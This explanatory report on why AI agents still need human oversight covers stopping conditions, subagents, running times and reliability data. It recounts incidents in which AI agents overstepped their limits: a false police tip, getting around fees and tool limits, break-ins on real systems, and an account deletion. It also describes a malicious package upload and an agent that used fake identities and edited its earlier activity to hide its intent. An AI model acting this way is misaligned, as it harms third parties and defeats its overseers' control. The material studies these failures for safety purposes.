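# Why more capable AI agents still need oversight: persistence, subagents, generated code and stopping

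## What agents and subagents are, and how long they now run unattended

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching a folder or sending an email, receives the result, and chooses the next action, until some condition ends the loop. Agents became everyday tools in 2025 and 2026, especially in programming, and people now let them run unattended for anywhere from a few seconds to several weeks.

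Oversight of an agent means that the people responsible for it can know what it is doing, judge it, and change or stop it in time. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but agents built on them may still need oversight because of how they work. They run for a long time, start other agents, write code faster than people read it, and often carry on where a person would have stopped or asked. Judging whether a more capable model fixes any of these problems requires defining some terms and knowing roughly how long agents run.

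### One task, step by step

Suppose a concert ticket website crashes whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe. A programmer asks a coding agent to find the bug, fix it, and make sure the tests pass.

The language model only produces text, so it cannot read or change the company's code by itself. The software around it, called the harness, sends it the instruction and a list of tools it may use. The model can respond with a tool call, which is a text request to use one of those tools, for instance to search the code for the function that saves names. The harness checks whether its permissions allow the action, carries it out, and adds the result (say, a list of three files) to the text the model reads next. The model's next tool call is to open the second file, and the harness returns the contents. The model then produces an edit, the harness makes it, and the next tool call is to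 run the tests. One test fails, so the model produces another edit, and this time all the tests pass.

The test that ends this process is called the stop condition. In this example, the harness stops when the model writes a message with no tool call in it. Other stop conditions don't depend on the model's judgment, such as a cap on the number of steps, a spent budget, or the programmer pressing a key. A run is all the work from the instruction to the stop, and the transcript is the record of everything the agent read, reasoned, did and said during it.

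The field has no agreed definition of an agent, but *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, quotes a workable one from the programmer Simon Willison: a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Prakash observes in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026) that most agents use the same loop, from coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code to personal assistants such as OpenClaw.

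Suppose the apostrophe bug may also occur elsewhere in the code. The agent can start a second agent, called a subagent, with written instructions to search the payment code for places that handle names the same way and report back. The subagent runs its own loop with its own working memory, and it doesn't have the programmer's original request unless the first agent passes it on. It might make forty tool calls and send back one paragraph. The first agent reads that paragraph but normally doesn't see the forty calls. It is now called an orchestrator, because it hands out tasks and combines the results. It could just as easily start five subagents at once.

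When the agent finishes, it submits its edits as a pull request, a proposed change to the code base that a colleague reviews before anyone merges it. The pull request shows what changed, but to learn how the agent arrived at those changes, or what it tried and abandoned, the reviewer has to read its transcript and a separate one for every subagent.

### From single steps to agents that never finish

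The programmer could have made this agent wait for approval before each step. That is slow, but a person sees every action before it happens. The programmer could also have given the agent the goal and left it unattended. The agent then works until it judges the goal met, so whether it stops at the right time depends on how good that judgment is. The ticket company's tests help the agent judge this, but for a request like "make the checkout page clearer" it has little to go on besides its own opinion.

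An always-on agent has no set end point. According to Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for companies that want to build one, the name describes what the user experiences. The agent is asleep most of the time, with no model running. It wakes when the user sends a message, another program sends a signal, or a timer goes off, for example at seven every morning. It does the work, saves information about what happened, and goes back to sleep until the next event. The saved information is its memory, so anything the harness does not save is gone by the next run.

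Anthropic's guide warns against letting each source of events call the agent directly, because two events that arrive together can start competing runs and a crash can lose an event. It recommends that every source write to an inbox, usually a database table, which a background program reads. Permissions limit what the agent may do once it is running, and an outbox carries its results to the user. Anthropic attributes the recent spread of such agents to better judgment in the models and to falling prices. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, its model Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than the earlier Opus 5.

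An always-on agent may run for very little of the day. In *Always-on assistants that are asleep most of the day*, the engineer Baeke (2026) describes a small platform he built for personal assistants, each of which runs for a few minutes a day. Between runs, the cloud service suspends the assistant's virtual computer and later restores it with its files and installed tools in place.

OpenAI also sells always-on agents, called dots, which it launched on September 29, 2026. In *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, an essay on a software vendor's blog, Reynar (2026) relays the company's description: each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and when its owner is busy elsewhere, it uses read-only tools to read the owner's connected apps and look for ways to help. One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved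 it.

An agent can also work on a single task for weeks but be active for only a small part of that time. Prakash describes one that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. It collects quotes from suppliers, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and waits three more weeks for the goods. Because its process may crash along the way, the software records each completed step and skips those steps after a restart, so a crash no longer ends the work. A stop condition ends the current run of an agent like this but doesn't remove the agent. Someone who checks between runs finds nothing running, but the next event starts the agent again.

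### Task length, running time and finished work

The question of how long agents run therefore has several answers. The best-known number in the field, the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long tasks take human experts, not how long agents run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

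The 27-hour figure measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. A model with that horizon may finish such a task in a fraction of the time, or fail at it in ten minutes.

The time horizon is also a rough estimate. At the start of 2026, the longest was about five hours. METR then estimated about 12 hours for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, but Cotra (2026), who works at METR, declined to take that figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the old task set had too few hard tasks to tell strong models apart. METR has since added much longer tasks. An outside reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were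 less certain. A plausible systematic error in the human times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from tasks that take humans three minutes to tasks that take thirty is much easier than moving from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If anything, that makes the recent doublings, all well above half an hour, more impressive than some of the early ones. The trend deserves more trust than any single value on it, and it holds for tasks whose success a program can check. Models did worse when METR tested their judgment by having them design new AI evaluations. METR's staff scored the evaluations and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows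 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Anthropic's February 2026 study is the most detailed source on how long agents run, though it is now a historical baseline. It measured turns in Claude Code, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled.

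That rise ran smoothly through several model releases. Each new model should have produced a jump if capability alone were the cause, so Anthropic concluded that other factors contributed, including users coming to trust the tool and giving it bigger jobs. Users' approval habits fit this explanation. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%, though some of the increase may only reflect people changing the default setting, which asks them to approve every action. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed, which requires someone to be watching.

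The newer running-time figures come from OpenAI and describe its own researchers, who are much heavier users than most. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September one of two reports with that title, shows that total agent running time in the research organisation was below total human working time until June, but reached 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday by mid-August. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). At list prices, this use cost $2,400 a day for the median researcher and as much as $23,000 at the top, as Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

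These totals combine the work of many agents, so they don't show how long any one agent ran. But 5.7 workdays is about 46 hours of agent work in a single day, which no researcher can follow as it happens.

Long runs do not always produce finished work. The November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), gives estimates for tasks that researchers had delegated to agents. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the gain may reflect researchers learning what to delegate, since the mix of tasks also changed. Success rates also varied widely by kind of work. They were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs a trained model for its users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding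 Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

Agents at OpenAI succeeded on slightly under half of jobs lasting two to four hours, while METR's best figure puts the 50% success point at 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that such gaps prove the benchmark trend badly overstates what agents can do in practice. At 80% reliability, it finds benchmark-style estimates 33 times longer than the horizon inside OpenAI. The exact multiple is open to doubt because it relies on an extrapolation from a general capability index to METR's scale, but the raw percentages also point to a gap. METR's tasks have checkable answers, while a researcher's request may be vague or depend on information the agent was never given. Both sets of numbers are rising fast, but in either setting an operator who leaves an agent running still has to check whether it finished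 the job. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

### Operators and developers

The operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent to work and is responsible for its use, like the ticket company. The developer builds the model or the harness. Anthropic builds both for Claude Code, but many firms rent a model from another company and write the harness themselves, so the agent has two developers with different powers.

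An operator can see the instruction, the pull request, the effects on its own systems and, if the harness keeps one, the transcript. It can rewrite the instruction, take away tools or passwords, set a budget and end the run, but it cannot retrain the model. If the model tends to keep going when it should ask, the operator can restrict it, give it firmer instructions or switch to another model.

The model's developer can change that tendency for everyone at once, and can withdraw a model, but its view of any particular job can be limited. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product. For agents that customers build on its models, it sees individual tool calls and the text sent with them, but cannot reliably link separate requests into one run. It could not tell whether the financial trades its model ordered were real or simulated. It estimated that 73% of tool calls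 had some human involvement, but treated this as an upper bound because Claude did the classifying and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. If the ticket company had built its own harness on Claude, Anthropic would see a search, two edits and some test results, but would not know whether anybody read the pull request.

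## The claim about capability and oversight, premise by premise

The programmer at the ticket company can fail to oversee an agent in several ways. If the programmer receives only the pull request, without the transcripts, they may never learn that the agent copied customer records to test its fix. Even with the transcripts, they may be unable to tell whether a change to the payment database is safe. And if they see and understand the problem at nine in the morning, they are too late to stop a change that went live at midnight.

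These are failures of knowing, judging and intervening, the three parts of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines human oversight as monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary. It adds that to intervene, a person needs both the understanding to recognise that something is wrong and the control to do something about it. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires that an overseer be able to, among other things, interpret the system's output, override it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar (European Commission, *Article 14*). *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) adds that the overseer has to want to prevent the harm. A manager whose bonus depends on the number of pull requests merged might know about a risk and have the power to stop it, but have little wish to.

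### Capability, reliability and alignment

A "better" model may be more capable, more reliable, or more aligned. Capability is how hard a task the model can complete. Reliability is whether it performs the same way each time, handles small changes, and can predict when it is likely to fail. Alignment is whether it does what the people it works for want it to do.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the gap between capability and reliability. They tested 15 models released over about two years on two benchmarks, one for general research tasks and one for simulated customer service, and ran each task five times. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, but so does one that always fails, so consistency doesn't require capability. An agent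 that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four of five attempts scores only 0.36.

Over those two years, accuracy rose a great deal, but overall reliability rose only a little and barely moved on the research tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and newer models have replaced the best ones it tested. Still, it shows that an agent capable of doing a task may not complete it every time.

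An agent can also be reliable without being aligned. A coding agent that deletes every test it fails is perfectly consistent, but its users don't want that behavior. An agent may also be aligned but not capable enough, for example if it tries to follow a shop's refund policy but miscalculates the amount. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the customer-service tests.

### The five premises

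The argument that oversight needs separate work, however good the model, has five premises:

1. An agent works until it meets a stop condition, and it often judges that condition itself.
2. Instructions leave out most of what the person wants.
3. A more capable agent gets past obstacles that used to send it back to a person.
4. Human attention does not grow with the model's ability.
5. People use agents more as models improve.

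If all five premises are true, people will oversee a smaller share of the work unless someone builds oversight separately. The work could still become safer even as people oversee less of it.

**Stopping.** The first premise is partly just a description of the loop, but how well agents judge when to stop is open to dispute. In its February study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). This is evidence that agents do check in, but as Anthropic acknowledges, an agent that stops often may still stop at the wrong moments. A better test would compare an agent's stops with those of careful people doing the same job. The premise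 would be harmless if the two matched closely, but serious if the agent often kept going when those people would have stopped.

**Missing instructions.** Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) illustrates the second premise, that instructions are incomplete, with the request "buy me new shoes." The buyer also cares about size, price and delivery date, and probably about other things they haven't thought of. This premise is hard to deny. But a better model can guess more of what is missing, so the useful evidence is how often agents violate unstated wishes when given the short instructions people really write. If agents did so no more often than a good human assistant, the premise would be true but would matter very little.

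More capability can also mean that users have to state more restrictions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The shoe buyer needs to forbid the use of a colleague's credit card only if the agent is able to find it.

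**Obstacles.** Getting stuck used to provide some oversight by accident. An agent that lacked a password asked a person for it, and the person learned what the agent was trying to do. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected customers. The clearest theme in staff feedback was that the final model kept trying when it should have stopped at an obstacle and waited for a person. Versions without credentials for GitHub or the messaging service Slack sometimes went looking for some.

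Less than 0.01% of the model's monitored responses included attempts to get around restrictions. Most obstacles, such as a missing software package, are also ones that everybody wants the agent to get past. To support the third premise, a study would have to show agents getting past obstacles when their users would have wanted them to ask first. Finding that better models fix technical faults themselves but still ask about permissions would count against the premise.

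**Attention.** Anthropic's account of how it contains Claude reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives a later figure of 97%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so these rates don't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. But *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who stop paying close attention as approvals pile up. A direct test would plant harmful requests among the routine ones and measure what share of them people catch. The fourth premise would be much weaker if people with good tools caught as large a share in a run of 4,000 actions as in a run of 40.

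*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives the economic version of this premise, in which each task has two costs. The cost of automating the task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge. The cost of verifying the result is an expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the result is right, divided by the expert's experience. A compiler error shows up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to show, so some work is far more expensive to check than other work of similar difficulty.

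Computing power appears only in the first formula. As it grows, work gets cheaper to do but no cheaper to check, so a growing number of tasks are cheap for agents to do but too expensive for people to verify. A firm may profit from using unverified agents for those tasks while other people bear much of the risk.

The paper assumes this difference between the two costs without proving it. In its model, once a machine can do a check, such as running a software test, that check counts as ordinary work rather than verification. The checks that remain are expensive for people by definition. The authors do think that training and better tools can help people check more, and they urge firms to invest in both. Their point about incentives is stronger because it requires only that some work is costly to check and that some harm falls on others.

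Use of AI agents has certainly grown. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Agents have also gained access to more important systems. Anthropic writes in its account of containment that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. Such access is now routine there.

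It is less clear how much of this growth is due to better models, since falling prices and growing familiarity also encourage use. A study could test this by following the same organisations through a model upgrade. If they added agents and widened permissions soon afterwards, that would support the fifth premise. If most changed neither, that would cast doubt on it. Developers and operators can also choose not to expand use. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April because of the damage it could do.

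### Error rates against volume

An invented example shows how much the claim depends on the fifth premise. A company has one agent that takes 200 actions a day, and one action in 1,000 is harmful. One employee can check 200 actions a day. A better model then cuts the rate of harmful actions to 1 in 10,000, and the company responds by running 50 agents that take 400 actions a day each.

| | Old model, one agent | Better model, same use | Better model, fifty agents |
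|---|---|---|---|
| Actions a day | 200 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Harmful actions a day | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Share one person can check | 100% | 100% | 1% |

If use stays the same, the better model is ten times safer, and the employee still checks everything. With fifty agents, harmful actions go from one every five days to two every day, and the employee sees one action in a hundred. At 2,000 actions a day, the tenfold increase in volume cancels the tenfold improvement in safety, so harmful actions are as frequent as before, but the employee can check only 10% of the work.

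The example understates the benefit of the better model. If the company needed 20,000 actions a day regardless, the old model would produce 20 harmful ones, so the upgrade would be well worth having. The employee also doesn't have to choose 200 actions at random. Anthropic's February study estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible. At that rate, the fifty agents would take 160 irreversible actions a day, and one person could check all of them if the software could identify them in advance.

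The example also understates the risk from the better model, because it counts every harmful action as equally bad. In the system card, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date but also thought it likely to pose the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger because they hire the guide for harder climbs. Reckless actions were rarer than with earlier models, but their consequences tended to be more dramatic. In one case, a researcher asked an earlier version of the model to end a single evaluation job, and it ended all similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful.

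Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the system card, put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models." Its main findings included heavier autonomous use as well as capability. In a later system card, Anthropic said that by August it had become less certain of its risk estimates after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### The case that capability solves the problem

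Someone who expects capability to solve the problem can accept most of the premises. On this view, better models produce more work, but a smaller share of it needs checking, and the models can do much of the checking themselves.

More capable models seem to understand people better. Anthropic describes its latest models as more reliable at working out what users intend and at knowing when to check in. Anthropic sells those models, but Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton also found that recent models broke rules much less often and that their stated confidence matched their success rate more closely. An agent that correctly infers a user's unstated wishes has little need for longer instructions. When it gets past an obstacle without asking, the user usually wanted it to.

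Less supervision may then be a sensible response to better work. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The simpler explanation for that fall is that people had fewer mistakes to correct, though some of it could be inattention. Similarly, a manager can stop reading every email a good employee sends without being careless. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

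If models do the checking, human attention could stop being a limit altogether. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model decides whether actions may go ahead, and this matched or outperformed manual review on every measure Anthropic tested. Companies can buy more of this checking as they add agents. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, argues that as computing power expands, the economy will automate all "bottleneck" work, the tasks essential for unhindered growth. If human verification is such a bottleneck, his argument implies that machines will take it over too.

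Economists who expect people to keep an important role also disagree with Catalini and his co-authors. Catalini and colleagues contrast their model with one by Agrawal and colleagues, in which better AI tools make flexible human judgment more valuable and full automation less likely. Firms would then have a commercial reason to keep people involved. Catalini and colleagues reply that agents will learn such judgment too, leaving verification as the scarce resource.

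The optimistic case is convincing about the average task but harder to apply to rare failures, because someone has to measure how rare they are. Suppose the employee in the example wants to be 95% confident that fewer than one action in 10,000 is harmful. The employee would have to check about 30,000 actions and find none harmful, which would take 150 days at 200 a day. Confirming a limit of one in 1,000 would take 15 days. A better model therefore takes more checking to confirm its error rate, and the company may well have switched to another model before the employee finishes.

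More capable agents also don't always have good judgment. When Anthropic gave three agents conflicting instructions for rewriting the same program, its most capable models often locked the other agents out before trying to negotiate. With Mythos 5, though, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

How much a model helps by checking an agent depends on whether the two make different mistakes. If the checker misses one harmful action in ten, and its misses are unrelated to the agent's errors, it cuts the rate of harmful actions from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. If it misses exactly the actions that the agent wrongly thought were fine, it adds nothing. Catalini and colleagues expect AI checkers to share blind spots with the agents they check, which would give firms false confidence. This could happen because agents built on the same model can make the same choices. In Anthropic's experiments, when 30 such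 agents started work on a game together, 18 gave their branch of the code exactly the same name. A checker built on a different model might share fewer assumptions with the agent, and a company can test this by planting known errors and comparing which ones each model misses.

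## Carrying on past a limit that should have stopped the work

An agent is persistent when it continues toward a goal after an obstacle, a failure, or a sign that the goal or method needs rethinking. Getting past an obstacle without asking is one example. An agent with no persistence would have given up on the ticket company's apostrophe bug after the first failed test.

But persistence also covers behaviour nobody wants. Suppose the tests fail because a software package is missing. An agent that installs the package and runs the tests again is retrying usefully, because it has learned from the failure. An agent that makes the same edit forty times and gets the same error is looping, which wastes money until the budget runs out. An agent that fixes the bug and then redesigns the whole sign-up form has widened the task. It may not have broken any rule, but somebody now has to review a form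 they didn't ask for. If the harness denies an agent access to the customer database and the agent gets in with a password from a colleague's old notes, it has worked around a restriction.

In a transcript, a workaround can look just like useful retrying, since in both the agent hits an obstacle, tries another way and succeeds. The difference is whether the person who set the limit would see the new route as permitted. Nobody at the ticket company left the package out to keep the agent from using it, but whoever closed the database did mean to keep the agent out. That person would object to the agent using a colleague's password, even though they had never mentioned it.

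The person who set the limit may not be the person who gave the agent its task. If a website charges for its data, the agent's user may be happy to get it for free, but the website set the price. The test can also be inconclusive, because a failed connection may be a fault or a deliberate block. An agent that can't tell which would have to ask.

### Forms, fees and a false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes what Claude models did on real websites and servers during tests and in the company's own work. Anthropic sorted the cases into four categories:

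- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the model's own web-reading tool

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic called most of the behaviour persistence, but it used the word more narrowly, for cases in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping," according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The last two categories clearly fail the test, because a site owner who charges a fee does not regard avoiding it as permitted, and a developer who limits which pages a tool can open does not regard getting around that limit as permitted either.

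The best-known case is harder to classify. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, the model opened a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and used the tip form to report that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene. The page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions."

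Nothing had blocked the model, so the tip was closer to widening the task than to working around a restriction. Still, whoever wrote the rule against destructive submissions would be very unlikely to allow a false statement to investigators in a murder case. A more capable model might well have understood that, so greater capability could help in such cases.

Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier. The tip did little damage because the police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, and they called the delay "unacceptable." Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

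### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

The earlier break-ins happened while Anthropic was testing how well its models could hack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, covers four incidents involving four models and seven runs. In each, the model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a secret (the flag) from a target machine. A misconfiguration in the test environment, which an outside partner had built, left the model with internet access, although according to all four prompts it had none. None of the prompts listed the systems the model was allowed to attack. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and no person intervened.

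In every incident, the model entered real systems unrelated to the exercise. The table shows how this happened in the most aggressive of the four Opus 4.7 runs.

| Model | Trouble with the task | What its reasoning called the outside systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget |
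| Opus 4.7 | It could not find the flag | A real company that was part of the exercise | The company's server stopped responding |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Other competitors' targets in a replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Mythos 5 | It struggled to carry out its chosen plan | A simulation | The session timed out |

Only the research model ended its own attack, and it may have done so by chance. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts.

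The Opus 4.6 version recognised that it had made the task impossible and used a command to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. It tried to give up seven more times. Meanwhile, it kept looking for its target, broke into an outside organisation's machine, collected more passwords, changed settings and read one person's personal information. Anthropic is less worried about this incident than about the other three, largely because the model tried to abort. The broken command only partly explains the incident, because the model never considered in its reasoning whether it was authorised to attack the outside machine.

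Anthropic also tested the research model with instructions that let it end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When resumed from the point where the target shut down, the model quit within four turns every time. From a later point, when it was already debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

Anthropic faulted the models for *biased reasoning*, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify continuing, and for *recklessness*, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Both were worst in Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, apparently all run by security companies that scan new packages. The model used credentials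 leaked from one of these machines to enter the database of the company running it.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 noted that part of its surroundings "smells like the REAL internet." In the next step, it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the run, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly reached that conclusion for only about 1% of the evidence.

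Another experiment suggests that Mythos 5's false belief that it was not on the real internet had little effect on whether it attacked. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model mentioned that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. The model dropped its original route to PyPI only when a tool result included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

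Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company, but it assumed it had permission because the company had almost the same name as the fictional one in the exercise and could be reached from the exercise network. It downloaded users' data and deleted an account. When Anthropic paused the run and asked whether the model was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's working system, the model conceded every time that it was not authorised to act on that system. The model could judge its authorisation correctly, but in reruns of key moments its reasoning raised the question of permission only 1.5% of the time.

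### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted hacking exercises on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. These came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

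Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic had found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents, so this one was worse in that respect. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found that the effort caused no real-world harm.

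The test conditions were deliberately permissive. AISI turned on internet access so that agents could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It had no live monitoring designed for the exercise. It also didn't tell the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier experience hadn't made it clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions.

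### Why the agents kept going

One proposed cause is training that rewards completion. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on whether the task got done, an agent that slips past a legitimate barrier unnoticed gets full marks, while one that stops there scores no better than one that couldn't do the task.

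Anthropic has training tasks that correct for this behavior. A legitimate barrier makes each task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the barrier. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early examples of these tasks, and another without them but with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Staff found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it although it did slightly worse on alignment tests. The company now calls removing the tasks a mistake.

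In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further on a wider set of alignment tasks. The copy's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The released Mythos 5, which had started from the same point, reached 4.1.

The released model improved too, so ordinary training did not make biased reasoning worse overall. Milder forms of biased reasoning also did not increase during training in the models Anthropic examined, and the company found no single root cause. The evidence that the models had too little practice at stopping is stronger than the evidence that rewards for finishing made them steadily worse.

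Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended. It then tested several models in a simulation inspired by a July incident in which OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The version trained on those tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did.

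Agents may also treat obstacles as puzzles to solve. In a capture-the-flag exercise this is usually right, because the designers meant the player to overcome the obstacles. Much of the models' training also takes place on simulated websites and computers. Some of these were broken in ways that ruled out the intended solution, and Mythos 5 sometimes made up data or guessed passwords instead. In one case, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card. It correctly believed it was in a sandbox and reasoned that this made the payment fine. Such behaviour appeared in only about 0.025% of its training episodes, but Anthropic suspects that so much practice in simulations may lead models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

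The problem seems to get worse when a task appears impossible. In some of UK AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. That can't fully explain the behavior, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still targeted real people.

Finally, people often don't state limits as rules. "You have no internet access" describes a situation without forbidding anything. Once an agent finds a working connection, the sentence is false, and the agent has to work out what the person who wrote it would have wanted. A careful human tester would probably stop and report the mistake. The police tip happened for a similar reason, because the instructions forbade destructive submissions but didn't mention forms.

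Stating the limit helps a great deal, but the effect can fade quickly. Anthropic inserted a message into the Mythos 5 transcript that restricted the model to the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. Opus 4.7 left the real company alone in every rerun that included a forceful note from the operator prohibiting access.

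Even an outright ban did not always stop Mythos 5 from attacking. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the attack from AISI's incident in a simulation and added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the model's summary of its earlier work. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts. All these warnings came when the models were already deep in a task, so they don't show how well a clear rule at the outset would have worked. But they suggest that an operator should not rely on a single instruction to restrain a model for thirty hours.

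### Were the tests too artificial?

It is fair to object that these were hacking exercises in which the models had been told to attack, some of the tasks had become impossible, and the usual filters were off. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The hacking filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity.

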